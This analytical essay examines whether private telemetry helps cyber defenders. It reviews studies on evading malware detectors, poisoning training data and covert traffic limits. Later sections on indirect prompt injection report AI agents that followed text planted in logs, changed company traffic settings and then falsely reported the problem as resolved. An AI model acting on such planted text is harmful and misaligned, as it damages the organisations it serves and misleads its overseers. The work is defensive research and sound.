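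In November 2023, Google announced RETVec, a small text-processing model with 230,000 parameters. Google says that using it in Gmail improved spam detection by 38% over the previous system and reduced false positives by more than 19%. Gmail already had an enormous collection of email, so the improvement probably came from better text processing rather than from more data, though Google does not say whether it also changed the training data.

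Google reports that AI on VirusTotal, which it owns, detected up to 70% more malicious scripts than traditional methods alone. It credits both the AI's ability to reason about code and VirusTotal's large historical collection of malware, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the data. CrowdStrike's comparison of SafeMind with general models has a similar problem.

The small detectors that Kaya and colleagues tested could not reason about an unfamiliar program as a general model can. Lohn expects AI to become reliable first at common security tasks, which have many human examples to learn from. An AI with real expertise could also handle rare tasks with little data, as human experts do. For a new attack with only three known samples, a model that can work out what the attack is designed to do might beat a specialised detector trained on millions of older files.

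Such a model would still need data on what is normal at a particular company, because general knowledge does not cover whether an accountant there usually copies 40 gigabytes to a backup server on Fridays. It could find this in last month's logs without being trained on them. This use of telemetry suffers less from drift because the logs are current. It also depends less on a vendor's pooled data, so any organisation with decent logs and access to a good model could benefit.

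The two kinds of improvement may therefore help different defenders. Pooled records are most useful for recognising attacks that other customers have already suffered, while a company's own records are most useful for noticing unusual activity. The company's records become more valuable as general models get better at analysing them, but an intruder can also read some of them and would have the same models to analyse them.

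### How much can hide in normal traffic?

Lohn describes the limits on detection in general terms. Research on covert communication, in which a sender tries to pass a message without a watcher noticing that one exists, gives an exact version of those limits.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proved what is now called the square-root law. The sender and recipient share a secret code, and random noise affects the signal that reaches both the recipient and a watcher trying to detect it. Over n uses of the channel, the sender can transmit a number of bits proportional to √n while the watcher does little better than guessing whether a message was sent. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, then as n increases, either the watcher almost certainly detects the message or the recipient cannot read it reliably.

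*Fundamental Limits of Covert Packet Insertion* (Soltani, Goeckel and colleagues, 2019) studies the version closest to network telemetry. A legitimate user sends data packets at random times, and a hidden sender adds extra ones. The watcher cannot tell who sent a packet, but knows the normal timing pattern and looks for departures from it.

Suppose the legitimate user sends a million packets a day on average. In the simplest random model, the daily count typically varies by the square root of that number, or 1,000 packets, so a few hundred extra packets would be hard to notice but 10,000 would stand out. If normal traffic is 100 times greater, the typical variation rises to 10,000. An attacker can then hide only about ten times more packets, and their share of total traffic falls by a factor of ten.

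Let λ be the normal number of packets per second, T the number of seconds the watcher observes, and Δ the number of packets per second the hidden sender adds. Soltani and colleagues use relative entropy to measure how far the altered traffic differs from normal traffic, and here it is at most Δ²T/2λ. To keep it below a fixed limit as T grows, the sender has to reduce Δ in proportion to √(λ/T), so the total number of hidden packets, ΔT, grows in proportion to √(λT).

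Defenders benefit from keeping records for a long time. A sender who wants to stay hidden for 100 days can add only about ten times as many packets in total as one hiding for a single day, or about a tenth as many per day.

Additional information about normal activity also helps, but in a different way. *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a watcher who has everything that could physically be known about the public part of a signal. The watcher subtracts a best estimate of that part and examines what is left. The hidden message can still grow with √n, but its size is proportional to the variance of what is left, so better information that halves this variance also halves the amount that can be hidden, however long the watcher observes.

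The limit disappears when hidden activity can match normal activity exactly. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) showed that on some channels a sender can mix signals so that they are statistically identical to silence. The amount of hidden information can then grow in proportion to n, so 100 times as much traffic can hide 100 times as much information. *Covert Communications on Renewal Packet Channels* (2016) found the same linear growth when the timing of packets carries the information and the sender adds no packets.

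Intrusions can resemble either case. Copying a large database out of a company adds traffic, so the square-root law is a reasonable guide to why a thief might have to copy it slowly. A login with a stolen password, however, may match a real login exactly, in which case a million more records of real logins would not expose it. The defender would need another kind of record, such as one showing that the employee was asleep or on a plane at the time.

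The theorems also assume a watcher who knows exactly what normal activity looks like. A real defender has to estimate this from past data, and normal activity keeps changing. Ahmadi and colleagues exclude cases where the watcher remains uncertain about the noise level, and they cite work showing that such uncertainty can let a sender hide much more. But the watcher in the packet model sees only timing, while EDR software also records which program sent the data and which account ran it. A defender with those records may catch an intruder whose traffic would pass a purely statistical test.

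Many intruders also need to hide only a little traffic. A few hundred packets may be enough to steal a password file or start a program that encrypts a server, and the law limits only how the hidden amount grows. A vendor with 100 times more customers doesn't automatically make hiding harder at any one of them. The vendor may recognise a known attack sooner, but an intruder in one company's network still has to blend into only that company's traffic and imitate only its normal behaviour.

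## Can attackers get past detectors without seeing the data?

Vendors keep their telemetry private, but they sell the detectors they build from it. The main objection to the vendors' argument is that each detector verdict reflects what the vendor learned from that telemetry. An attacker who only needs to know whether one program will get through may be able to query the detector instead of obtaining the data.

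Suppose a detector catches 90% of the variants of a malicious program that an attacker could write, and the attacker tests variants privately before using any. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 variants evades detection is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If private data raises the detection rate to 99%, that chance falls to about 18%, and the attacker needs an average of 100 variants instead of 10. Better data therefore helps mainly by making the attacker do more work, and AI reduces the work of writing each variant.

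Assuming that each variant has an independent chance of evading detection favours the attacker, because a detector that recognises something all the variants share would catch the hundredth as easily as the first.

### How much the attacker can see

Evasion tests assume different levels of access to the detector, so their success rates are hard to compare. In some, the attacker has the detector's full model, including its parameters. In others, the attacker has only a public component of a larger system, or sees only the detector's verdicts. An attacker who can't even query the detector can only use files that fooled another detector and hope they fool this one too.

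Ponte and colleagues consider it plausible for an attacker to have full knowledge of a commercial product, because vendors install some of their models on customers' computers, where an attacker may be able to extract them. The training data stays with the vendor, but the model contains much of what the vendor learned from that data.

In *REPLICANT*, McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained an AI system to alter malicious Android apps so that detectors label them harmless. With full access to detectors that had no special defences, the system succeeded 99.9% of the time over a three-year test period.

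### A public component inside Gmail

Gmail checks attachments for known malware, identifies each one's file type, and sends it to a scanner that specialises in that type. It identifies file types partly with Magika, a model Google has published. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* that Gmail was using the same parameters as the public version. The researchers, who worked at Google and Google DeepMind, could therefore attack Gmail's file-type identification with full knowledge of Magika while treating the scanners behind it as unknown.

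Changing 13 bytes of a file made Magika misidentify it 90% of the time, and making more changes worked every time. Google could not have prevented this by training the specialised scanners on more private data, because the altered files went to the wrong scanner.

The 90% figure is for Magika alone. For the whole filter, the researchers demonstrated that one malicious PDF could reach a second account they controlled. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and the changes needed to get it past Gmail's other checks might stop some recipients' computers from opening it. The demonstration shows that the filter could fail, but not how often.

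The researchers then tried retraining Gmail's model so that it no longer matched the public version, which cut the attack's success rate to 35% with ten bytes changed. But an attacker could restore much of that success by training several models and looking for changes that fooled all of them. The researchers assumed that the attacker had data similar but not identical to Google's, so keeping the training data private was not enough to protect the model.

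A secret key worked much better. The new model uses the key to scramble a file's bytes before examining them, so an attacker's copy with a different key learns different patterns. Even an attacker who trained 512 copies and changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail. It would not stop an attacker who stole the key, and it might not stop one who made a very large number of queries.

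### Verdicts alone

In McFadden and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker has much less information about the target detector. The AI system first practises on a detector that the attacker has trained. It then gets up to 20 queries to the target for each malicious app, and each query returns only "malicious" or "harmless". The experiment covered seven types of Android detector, which used three sets of app features, in 1,764 combinations of practice detector and target. On average, the success rate was 78.8% and the system used 7.4 queries per app.

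The next table compares this with an attacker who alters an app until it fools the practice detector and then sends it to the target without any queries.

| How the practice detector differed from the target | Success with no queries | Success with up to 20 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Only in its training data | 59.4% | 96.6% |
| Also in the type of model | 44.7% | 87.4% |
| Also in the app features it used | 42.5% | 78.8% |
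| In model type, features and training period | 41.3% | 73.0% |

Queries helped in every case. An attacker with 20 queries and a practice detector that differed from the real one in every respect did better than an attacker with a close match and no queries. Much of this gain came from being able to try again. An attacker who made random changes with the same 20 queries succeeded 59.4% of the time.

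These laboratory detectors missed about 64% of malware from 2022 before anyone altered it, so the researchers tested evasion only on apps that every target detected. The practice detectors and the targets were also trained on separate samples of the same public collection. A vendor's private data might differ from public data much more than these samples differ from each other, as Kaya and colleagues found when they compared sandbox recordings with recordings from customers' computers. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well the attack would work against a detector trained on a kind of data the attacker has never seen.

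It does connect evasion with concept drift. The evasion success rate rose to 89.4% for malware from two years after the target detector's training period, and to 95.4% for malware from three years after. An old detector is apparently easier to evade even with malware it would otherwise still catch. Fresh data may therefore be worth more than its effect on ordinary detection rates suggests.

Commercial antivirus products are a better test, because outsiders have not seen the data behind them. In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used only the verdicts of 11 products to build a copy of each. When tested on files not used to build them, the copies agreed with the real products 97.4% of the time.

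The copies had learned many of the products' mistakes, which are what an attacker wants to know about. Agreement alone can be misleading, since any two good detectors will agree about most files. But the products were right about only 91.5% of the test files, so a perfect detector would have agreed with them 91.5% of the time, and the copies agreed with them more often than that.

High agreement between a copy and the real product was not enough for reliable evasion. Two general-purpose attacks that relied on the copies' verdicts got malware past the real products 9% and 21% of the time. An attack that used more detailed information from the copies succeeded 84% of the time. After seven months of updates, agreement for the seven products that could be retested had fallen only from 97.5% to 95.9%, and the detailed attack's success rate had fallen by about seven percentage points. At that rate,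 an attacker would not need to repeat the work often.

This is the strongest evidence that verdicts can replace private data, but it covers only static detection, in which a product examines a file without running it. The researchers ran the products offline or in isolation and warn that cloud analysis or monitoring of the running program might still catch the altered files. They also left out the roughly 7% of malware whose verdict depended on many parts of the file.

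### Attacks that never touch the product

Attackers do much worse when they practise on a different detector from the one they need to evade. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, produced about 78,000 altered Windows files from two malware collections and measured success against EMBER, an open academic classifier. Of the files that EMBER originally detected, 98.4% in one collection and 92.2% in the other evaded it after alteration.

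They then submitted altered files to VirusTotal, which ran 70 antivirus engines at the time. They looked separately at ten products that a testing organisation had rated highly. Most of the ten resisted well, although a few were weaker. Altered files got past some of the other engines fairly consistently.

The attack programs were trained against academic classifiers, not these products. Programs that targeted EMBER did especially poorly against the leading products. Košťál and Jureček cite an earlier program that fooled EMBER 54% of the time but commercial products only 2%, while random changes fooled the commercial products about 12% of the time. Training a program to beat one detector can evidently make it less effective against another than random changes are.

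VirusTotal's versions of the products may lack the cloud analysis that customers get, so the real products could be stronger than they appeared. The study also didn't check whether the altered files still worked, so some that got through may have been broken. With those reservations, the contrast with Yang and colleagues' 84% suggests that leading products resist attacks partly because attackers haven't practised on them, though a serious attacker can usually get a copy to practise on.

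### From a file to a whole intrusion

Fooling a file scanner is only one step in an intrusion. In the earlier stolen-password example, the defender could still have noticed the login, the program's behaviour or the copying.

Ponte and colleagues tested how much extra layers of detection help. Their detector first checks a file for signatures (patterns found in known malware), then applies a static model, and finally runs any undecided files in an emulator to examine their behaviour. In the most robust version, the signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker did. The defender therefore benefited from hiding which signatures it used, even though the researchers had collected all 236 from public sources.

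The behavioural layer did depend on the amount of data. It stopped some attacks when trained on all 67,611 available recordings, but almost none of the attacks that reached it when trained on only 3,373. This is some of the best evidence that a larger collection makes a detector harder to evade. But no attack in the study tried to fool the behavioural layer directly, because the available tools were immature. It might contribute less against a determined attacker.

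Recent tests on working endpoint products are less encouraging. In *BypassGym*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) had five inexpensive AI models try to run malicious programs on Windows machines protected by six products, and the products failed to block 71 of 90 attempts. One product blocked none of the 15 attempts against it, while another blocked ten. A year earlier, Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time* described a researcher's small, specially trained model that got past Defender at that rate.

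Query access mattered less in Yuan and colleagues' test than the earlier results suggest. Of the 71 successful attempts, 58 needed only one test against the product. In a separate comparison of two models, pass-or-fail feedback gave no improvement over a single try, while more detailed feedback helped somewhat. The models did rely on a supplied collection of published knowledge about evasion. Without it, one model's successes fell from 17 of 18 to 13, and the other's from 15 to 9. Attackers may therefore be able to use what others have already learned about a product instead of querying it themselves.

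But the researchers counted an attempt as successful if the product didn't stop the program, even if it raised an alert. No SOC was reading the alerts, and the test ended after a few simple commands and file transfers. A good SOC might have started investigating some of those 71 programs within minutes.

An attacker can buy the vendor's product but can't buy a copy of the victim's SOC or easily find out in advance which activity the victim considers normal. Suppose the company's detector flags a 40-gigabyte copy by the accountant because the accountant never copies that much on a Tuesday. The attacker can test the detector only by copying the files, and a failed test may expose the intrusion. The objection about query access is therefore much stronger against a vendor's pooled data, which shapes a product that anyone can test, than against an organisation's own records. It weakens Google's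 proposal to pool data more than it weakens Venables's version of the vendors' argument.

An intruder who is already inside can still learn about the defenses by reading some of the logs or watching how staff react. They may also avoid unusual activity, for example by copying only files that the stolen account normally opens. None of these studies ran the most important test, in which an adaptive attacker attempts a whole intrusion against a staffed SOC.

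### Can vendors learn from attempts?

Vendors can reply that attackers can expose a program by testing it against the vendor's product. If the product sends records of those tests to the vendor, the vendor can learn to detect the program before the attacker uses it. Of all the replies, this one depends most directly on private telemetry, because normally only the vendor receives those records. It assumes that the attacker's test machine sends them.

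In a rough test, Yuan and colleagues ran the 71 successful programs again one to four weeks later, after giving each product a day to update, and 62 still worked. One product accounted for five of the nine failures, and three products stopped none of the programs that had beaten them before. In four of the nine failures, the program kept running but did not connect to its controller, so the product may not have been responsible.

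The vendors were perhaps slow to learn because each program had run on only one or two research machines. A program that criminals used against hundreds of customers would leave many more traces, and some victims would report it. Those traces and reports would protect later customers but not the first ones, and they would do little against an attacker who can use an AI agent to write a new program for each victim.

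### Limiting and watching queries

A vendor can also limit queries. Yang and colleagues needed about 67 queries for each malicious file in their dataset, or several million per product. They note that most of the products they tested had no strict query limits. A limit could make this kind of copying much harder, but the vendor can only enforce it reliably if the verdicts come from its own servers. An attacker can query an offline scanner as many times as their own computer allows.

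Defenders could also keep a record of past queries to spot someone gradually working out how to fool a model. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposed this defence and showed how attackers could defeat it by disguising their queries.

Later query-monitoring defences did better against malware attacks. In *MalProtect* (2023), an attack using only the detector's verdicts evaded ordinary detectors more than 70% of the time on average. It still succeeded more than 60% of the time in most cases against earlier query-monitoring defences, but at most about 18% of the time against MalProtect.

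Defences that monitor queries also produce false positives. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks such a defence can detect at a given false positive rate. A software company that scans each new build of its program submits a series of similar files, as an attacker does, so a defence strict enough to catch every attacker might also block legitimate customers. Attacks that need few queries are harder to recognise because the defender has less to compare, and McFadden and colleagues' system needed only seven or eight per app.

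Query records are private telemetry, so this reply does depend on private data, but it doesn't require a large historical collection. A new vendor could start keeping query records on its first day, and would learn more about its own attackers from them than from another company's archive.

### Training on attacks

In adversarial training, developers alter malware to fool their own detector, then retrain it on data that includes the altered files, labeled as malware. McFadden and colleagues did this for 15 rounds. Afterwards, their own attack succeeded 9.9% of the time and a different attack 16.3%, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the detector.

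Hardening the detectors lowered their average F1 score in the first month of testing from 0.804 to 0.748, a noticeable loss for a company that already has too many false alerts. But over three years without updates, the hardened detectors did slightly better than the originals, perhaps because the altered apps resembled some later malware.

The protection depended heavily on the developers knowing what attackers could do. In another test, which trained the detectors against half of the available changes, an attacker restricted to that half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could use all the changes succeeded 91.3% of the time. A vendor that trains against last year's attacks may therefore overestimate how well its detector will stop new ones.

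Regular retraining can keep the protection from wearing off as ordinary malware changes. When the researchers updated the detectors each month with both new apps and altered ones, attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time over three years, and accuracy was almost as good as with ordinary retraining. But the attacker never changed its strategy, so the result shows only that a defender can adapt to new malware without losing protection against old attacks, which is easier than keeping up with an attacker who also adapts.

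Nasr and colleagues decided against adversarial training for Gmail. Training Magika to withstand changes of up to ten bytes lowered its accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, and raising the limit to 15 bytes lowered it to below 90%. Because Gmail scans billions of emails, even the smaller loss would affect many people. An attacker could still succeed by changing more bytes than the training had covered.

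None of these experiments needed private telemetry, since developers can generate the altered files themselves. Private data could help a vendor discover changes its developers had not thought of, particularly if the vendor sees them first at one customer and can then protect the others. The data's value would then depend on how quickly the vendor notices new methods.

### Detectors that certain changes cannot fool

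Developers can also design a detector so that some kinds of changes are guaranteed not to work. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, start with a list of changes that an attacker can make to a program without breaking it. Let φ(P) be the features that the detector measures in a program P, f the function that turns them into a score, and τ the score above which the detector labels a program malicious. The detector is robust if, whenever the attacker can turn P into P′ using the listed changes,

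f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P′)) ≥ τ.

A detector can be designed so that if it catches the original program, it also catches every version an attacker can make from it using a specified set of changes. One way is to use only features that those changes can increase but never decrease, and a maliciousness score that never falls when a feature increases. For example, an attacker without the source code can easily add material to a program but may be unable to remove much. If added material never lowers the score, the attacker can't make a detected program look harmless by adding to it.

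Gimenez and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any robust detector can be rewritten in this form if its features are first suitably transformed. The approach therefore doesn't have to be less accurate than other robust detectors, but developers have to find the right features.

The researchers tested several versions of the same type of model against eight attacks, using 200 malicious files. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random malicious file higher than a random harmless one, which would be 50% if it were guessing.

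| Version of the detector | AUC | Malware that no attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard features, no defence | 97.5% | 75% |
| Standard features, adversarial training | 97.6% | about 95% |
| Only features that known attacks did not lower | 93.8% | 100% |
| 40 hand-picked features | 92.3% | 99% |
| 40 hand-picked features, score can never fall | 76.2% | 100% |

Only the last version has the guarantee, and it would probably be useless as a SOC's main detector. Given a random malicious file and a random harmless one, it scores the harmless file higher about a quarter of the time, so catching most malware would mean a very large number of false alerts. The third version looks like a much better compromise, since no attack in the test beat it and it lost less than four points of AUC. But it could fail against an attack outside the test.

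The guarantee does not depend on private data, and it may even prevent a vendor from using some of its data fully. A detector can learn from records of ordinary work which features suggest that a program is harmless. But if the score can never fall when a feature increases, a rule meant to stop attackers from adding harmless features to evade detection, the detector can't use those features to lower the score.

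The guarantee also covers only the listed changes, and the researchers chose their 40 features assuming an attacker who lacks the malware's source code. That assumption is reasonable for a criminal who rents a finished program. But an attacker who uses an AI agent to write a new program has the source code and can ask for a version without the features that got the last one detected.

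## Can attackers corrupt the data that defenders rely on?

Attackers write part of the data that defenders use to catch them. A web server's log records the address each visitor asked for, and a failed login can record whatever username somebody typed. In the earlier stolen-password example, the intruder chose when to log in, which program to run and how much to copy. A company that trains a malware detector can't assume that nobody altered its data to fool it, whereas a company that trains a model to read X-rays usually can.

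An attacker can corrupt the examples a detector learns from, so that it later labels their malware harmless. They can also make a detector flag harmless activity until the defenders distrust it or switch it off. They can plant text in a log to mislead an AI agent that reads it, or stop a sensor from reporting at all. Corrupted training data has no effect until the vendor retrains its detector, while planted text can work as soon as an agent reads the log. Unlike the other methods, silencing a sensor usually requires some control over the machine it runs on.

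### Mislabelled files in the training data

Košťál and Jureček, who produced the 78,000 altered malware files described earlier, also tested what happens when such files enter a detector's training data with the wrong label. In their scenario, the attacker releases altered files rather than tampering with the training data directly. The defender labels these files using a second detector, which some of them fool. For each of two malware collections, the researchers trained 99 detectors, varying the share of altered files in the training data from 0.1% to 20% and the share of those files labeled "harmless" from 0% to 100%.

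The detector for the first collection missed 26.1% of altered malware when its training data contained no altered files, and 92.8% when altered files labelled harmless made up 0.5% of that data. Its F1 score on ordinary test files was 0.996 in both cases, so an engineer who checked only that score would not have noticed the difference.

For a vendor that trains on ten million files, half a percent would mean having to take in 50,000 bad ones. An attacker could make that many, since two academics made more on a university server, but getting them mislabeled is harder. When no more than 10% of the altered files were mislabeled, adding them generally made the detector better at catching altered malware, much as adversarial training does. In the first collection, the harm began when 20% were mislabeled, but the detector for the second, more varied collection still improved at 20%, and sometimes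 at 30%.

A vendor whose analysts confirm what a file does is therefore safer than one that copies another detector's verdicts, because its labels are more accurate. It is still exposed to a new kind of file that fools both its analysts and its other detectors.

The jump from 26.1% to 92.8% is probably close to a worst case. The first collection contained only a few malware families with many similar files, and the detector trained on it had an F1 score of just 0.43 on the second collection. A detector trained on more varied data might be harder to corrupt. The detector trained on the second collection already missed 72.9% of altered malware before any poisoning, so poisoning could raise that rate by at most 27.1 percentage points.

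In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes spam filter useless. A targeted version of the attack stopped a victim from receiving particular emails.

Spammers have tried to corrupt Gmail's spam filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam", hoping that the filter would learn to let such messages through (Bursztein, 2018, *Attacks against machine learning*). Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how far any of them shifted the filter. The attempts show that attackers will try to poison a detector when its owner gives them an easy way to supply labels, as Gmail does with its spam button.

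### Deliberate false alarms

An antivirus product that deletes an important system file can do more immediate damage than one that misses a virus. Kaspersky Lab (2015) says that someone exploited this in 2012 by uploading bad files to VirusTotal, and that several antivirus companies, including Kaspersky itself, then raised false alarms. Leading vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare what they knew. Kaspersky said in 2015 that it was still unclear who was behind the campaign.

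Kaspersky was responding to an accusation that it had run such a campaign itself. The Reuters report *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals* (Menn, 2015) quoted two unnamed former employees. They said that Kaspersky had begun tricking rivals' products into flagging harmless files more than a decade earlier, and that some of those products deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast. Kaspersky called the accusations "meritless and simply false", according to TechCentral.ie's *Kaspersky denies faking anti-virus info to thwart rivals* (2015). The three companies had noticed false alarms caused by outsiders but had no evidence that Kaspersky was responsible, according to eTeknix's *Kaspersky Faked Malware to Harm Rivals*.

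According to Krebs on Security (2015), the chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, said that both companies had experimented with ways to expose vendors that blindly accepted malware data from rivals. Such experiments differ from a secret campaign to damage competitors, which remains an unproven allegation. But the accounts agree that some vendors trusted each other's data enough for a false label to spread.

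An attacker can also cause false alarms without changing what the detector has learned. The smaller company in the base-rate example receives about ten true alerts and 1,000 false ones a day. If an attacker set off another 9,000 false alerts with odd but harmless activity, the share of true alerts would fall from 1% to 0.1%. The SOC might respond by raising its alert threshold or turning off the rule that produced the flood. Flooding should become less effective as SOCs automate, because an AI agent could read all 10,000 alerts, although some of them may contain text that an attacker wrote for the agent.

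### Text that misleads AI agents

A conventional detector turns a log entry into a score, but a large language model reads the entry as text and may treat an attacker's words in it as an instruction or an established fact. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker plants the text in data the model will read instead of addressing the model directly. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for use against AI agents.

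*When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, by Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (USENIX Security, 2026), reports the most detailed test of planted text in telemetry. It studies agents for IT operations, which use telemetry to diagnose faults in running software and then fix them or suggest a fix. Cisco and other companies have deployed this kind of AI, according to *Subverting AIOps Systems Through Poisoned Input Data* (Schneier on Security, 2025).

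The study's attacker was an outsider who could use only the public side of an application and knew nothing about the agent behind it. Applications often log details of failed requests, including user-supplied text, so the attacker could use failed requests to get text to the agent. The researchers combined three applications, two agent designs, two models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1) and three harmful goals, and ran each combination five times. In 90% of the 180 trials, the agent proposed or made the change the attacker wanted, such as replacing a program with an older version that had known flaws.

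The successful text gave a believable cause and remedy for the fault. Ten standard injections, most of which openly asked the model to drop its rules or play a role, never worked, even in the set-up that was easiest for the attacker. The agent recognised them as malicious about half the time and mostly ignored the rest. Injection filters from Microsoft and Meta caught none of the more believable text, and a third filter caught 15%.

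The attack succeeded 96% of the time against the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and somewhat less often, 84% of the time, against GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Both models are now old, and the test did not involve SOC work.

*Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested SOC tasks, but only on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and with artificial logs. The model had to label log entries, summarise them and recommend a response. It had no tools, so the attacker could only affect its output to the analyst. The study tried four types of planted text on 120 malicious entries for each task and defence. The table gives the highest success rate in each case, since an attacker would presumably choose whichever type worked best.

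| Defence | Attack labelled harmless | Summary hid or played down the attack | Model advised against acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 39% |
| Warning the model that log fields are untrusted | 17% | 75% | 37% |
| The same warning, plus removing suspicious phrases | 22% | 35% | 21% |
| The same warning, plus restricting the model to set answers | 33% | 38% | 20% |

Differences of less than about ten percentage points could be due to chance. Pandey and Bhujang report that average success fell from 26.6% without defences to 11.8% with set answers, but those averages include types of text that almost never worked. The most effective type still succeeded between a fifth and two-fifths of the time under that defence. Summaries were the weakest point, and a SOC could easily overlook the bad ones because the model rarely called an attack "harmless" outright. A check for that word alone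 would have missed nearly all of them.

As in Pasquini and colleagues' experiment, blunt orders to ignore previous instructions failed, with a success rate of 0% on the labelling task. A simulated analyst that Pandey and Bhujang built from earlier published results predicted a success rate of 92%. Findings about older models can evidently be badly wrong about later ones, and here they were too pessimistic.

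### Do newer models resist?

In April 2026, *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as agents that investigate faults in cloud systems. It planted 32 texts in the logs and ran each model on each one five times. The test environment intercepted the agents' commands, so nothing harmful ran. The table shows how often each model tried to run the planted command exactly as written.

| Model | Could investigate and fix | Told to report only |
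|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The two Claude models, among the newest in the test, did best. But Sonnet 4.6 issued some other dangerous command in 19% of trials with planted text and in none with harmless logs, so the planted text probably still influenced it. It recognised an injection in 72% of trials, so recognising the attack did not always keep it from acting unsafely.

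Four months later, researchers from Tenet Security reported a very different result with the same model, Sonnet 4.6. According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, they told the DEF CON security conference that planted text worked nine times out of ten against Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. A company's firewall correctly blocked the attacker's request and recorded it word for word. When someone asked the agent to review the blocked request, it changed the settings that direct the company's web traffic and email, then reported the problem as resolved.

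The two tests used different set-ups, but part of the gap may come from how hard each attacker tried. Shah wrote a fixed collection of texts and used it on every model. Tenet aimed at particular products. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes one laboratory test in which Tenet had an AI agent refine the wording after each refusal until the target accepted it. A model's score on a fixed test may therefore be a poor guide to how it will do against an attacker who adapts, and file detectors have the same weakness.

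*“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (Coker, 2026) repeats Tenet's claim that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. Tenet sells protection for AI agents, so it has an interest in alarming results. Its figure appears to count companies that use the affected products, whether or not they have connected an agent to them in a risky way. More usefully, SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible set-up, six of them confirmed Fortune 500 companies.

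Laboratory tests also omit the processing that logs go through before they reach the agent. Real systems shorten, reformat and discard parts of log entries, which might destroy planted text or occasionally make it more effective. John Seymour of Salesforce examined this on a real company's pipeline in *Poisoning the SOC*, a poster at the same conference. Seymour traced which attacker-written fields reached the SIEM and tested whether text in them could steer the SOC's agents. The possible effects include missed detections, investigations of decoys, agents that cannot reach a conclusion, and tools turned against the company. Seymour also warns that some defences only appear to work. The abstract supports the claim that planted text can matter in production, but it gives no success rates from which to estimate how often.

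### Silencing the sensors

Attackers tampered with logs long before AI agents read them. Pasquini and colleagues describe older attacks that forge entries or cut them short, often to hide malicious activity. They also cite experiments in which an attacker who had taken over part of a network altered its telemetry to mislead automated defence agents.

An intruder with administrator rights may be able to stop a machine's logging or delete its existing logs. Copies already sent to a central store are harder to reach, so it helps to send logs promptly. A sudden stop in logs can also warn the defender, but only if the defender knows that the machine should be sending them. Where many machines already lack the required logs, as the US federal rules allow, one more might not stand out.

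### Which defences hold up?

Pasquini and colleagues' defence relies on knowing where each piece of data came from. Before deploying the agent, the defender identifies which parts of the telemetry an outsider can write. Software then replaces those parts with neutral labels such as "User 12" before the agent sees them, always using the same label for the same text. People can still read the original logs.

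None of the attacks worked against agents with this defence. The agent was almost as useful with it, succeeding in 17 of 36 runs across 12 kinds of fault, compared with 18 of 36 without it. The defence can still fail if the defender overlooks a field, if a log entry has no regular structure, or if the attacker can reach the agent by another route, such as a compromised tool.

The defence may also suit IT operations better than security. An agent can usually fix a misconfigured server without knowing what a visitor typed, but in a SOC that text is often the evidence. An agent that sees only "User 12" asking for "Page 16" may be unable to tell an attack from a typing error. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attack to carry over readily to AI-run SOCs, but they did not test whether the defence would work there. A SOC could perhaps have a conventional detector examine the raw text and give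 the agent only a score. An attacker would then have to fool the detector instead.

It is also easy to lose track of where data came from when one AI system reports to another. In another of Tenet's demonstrations, an AI assistant for tracking software errors read a fake report and presented the attacker's remedy as its own finding. A coding agent accepted the finding and ran the attacker's program. To prevent this, every summary has to keep the warning that a passage came from an outsider. Pandey and Bhujang suggest requiring a model to cite the specific fields that support any judgement that an event is harmless.

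Limiting what an agent can do is more reliable than filtering what it reads. In Shah's test, Google's filter caught none of the 32 planted texts and Microsoft's caught one, although both recognised the same texts outside a log. An agent that can only read logs cannot change a company's settings, even if a planted text misleads it. It can still write a false summary, as did the model in Pandey and Bhujang's experiment, which had no tools.

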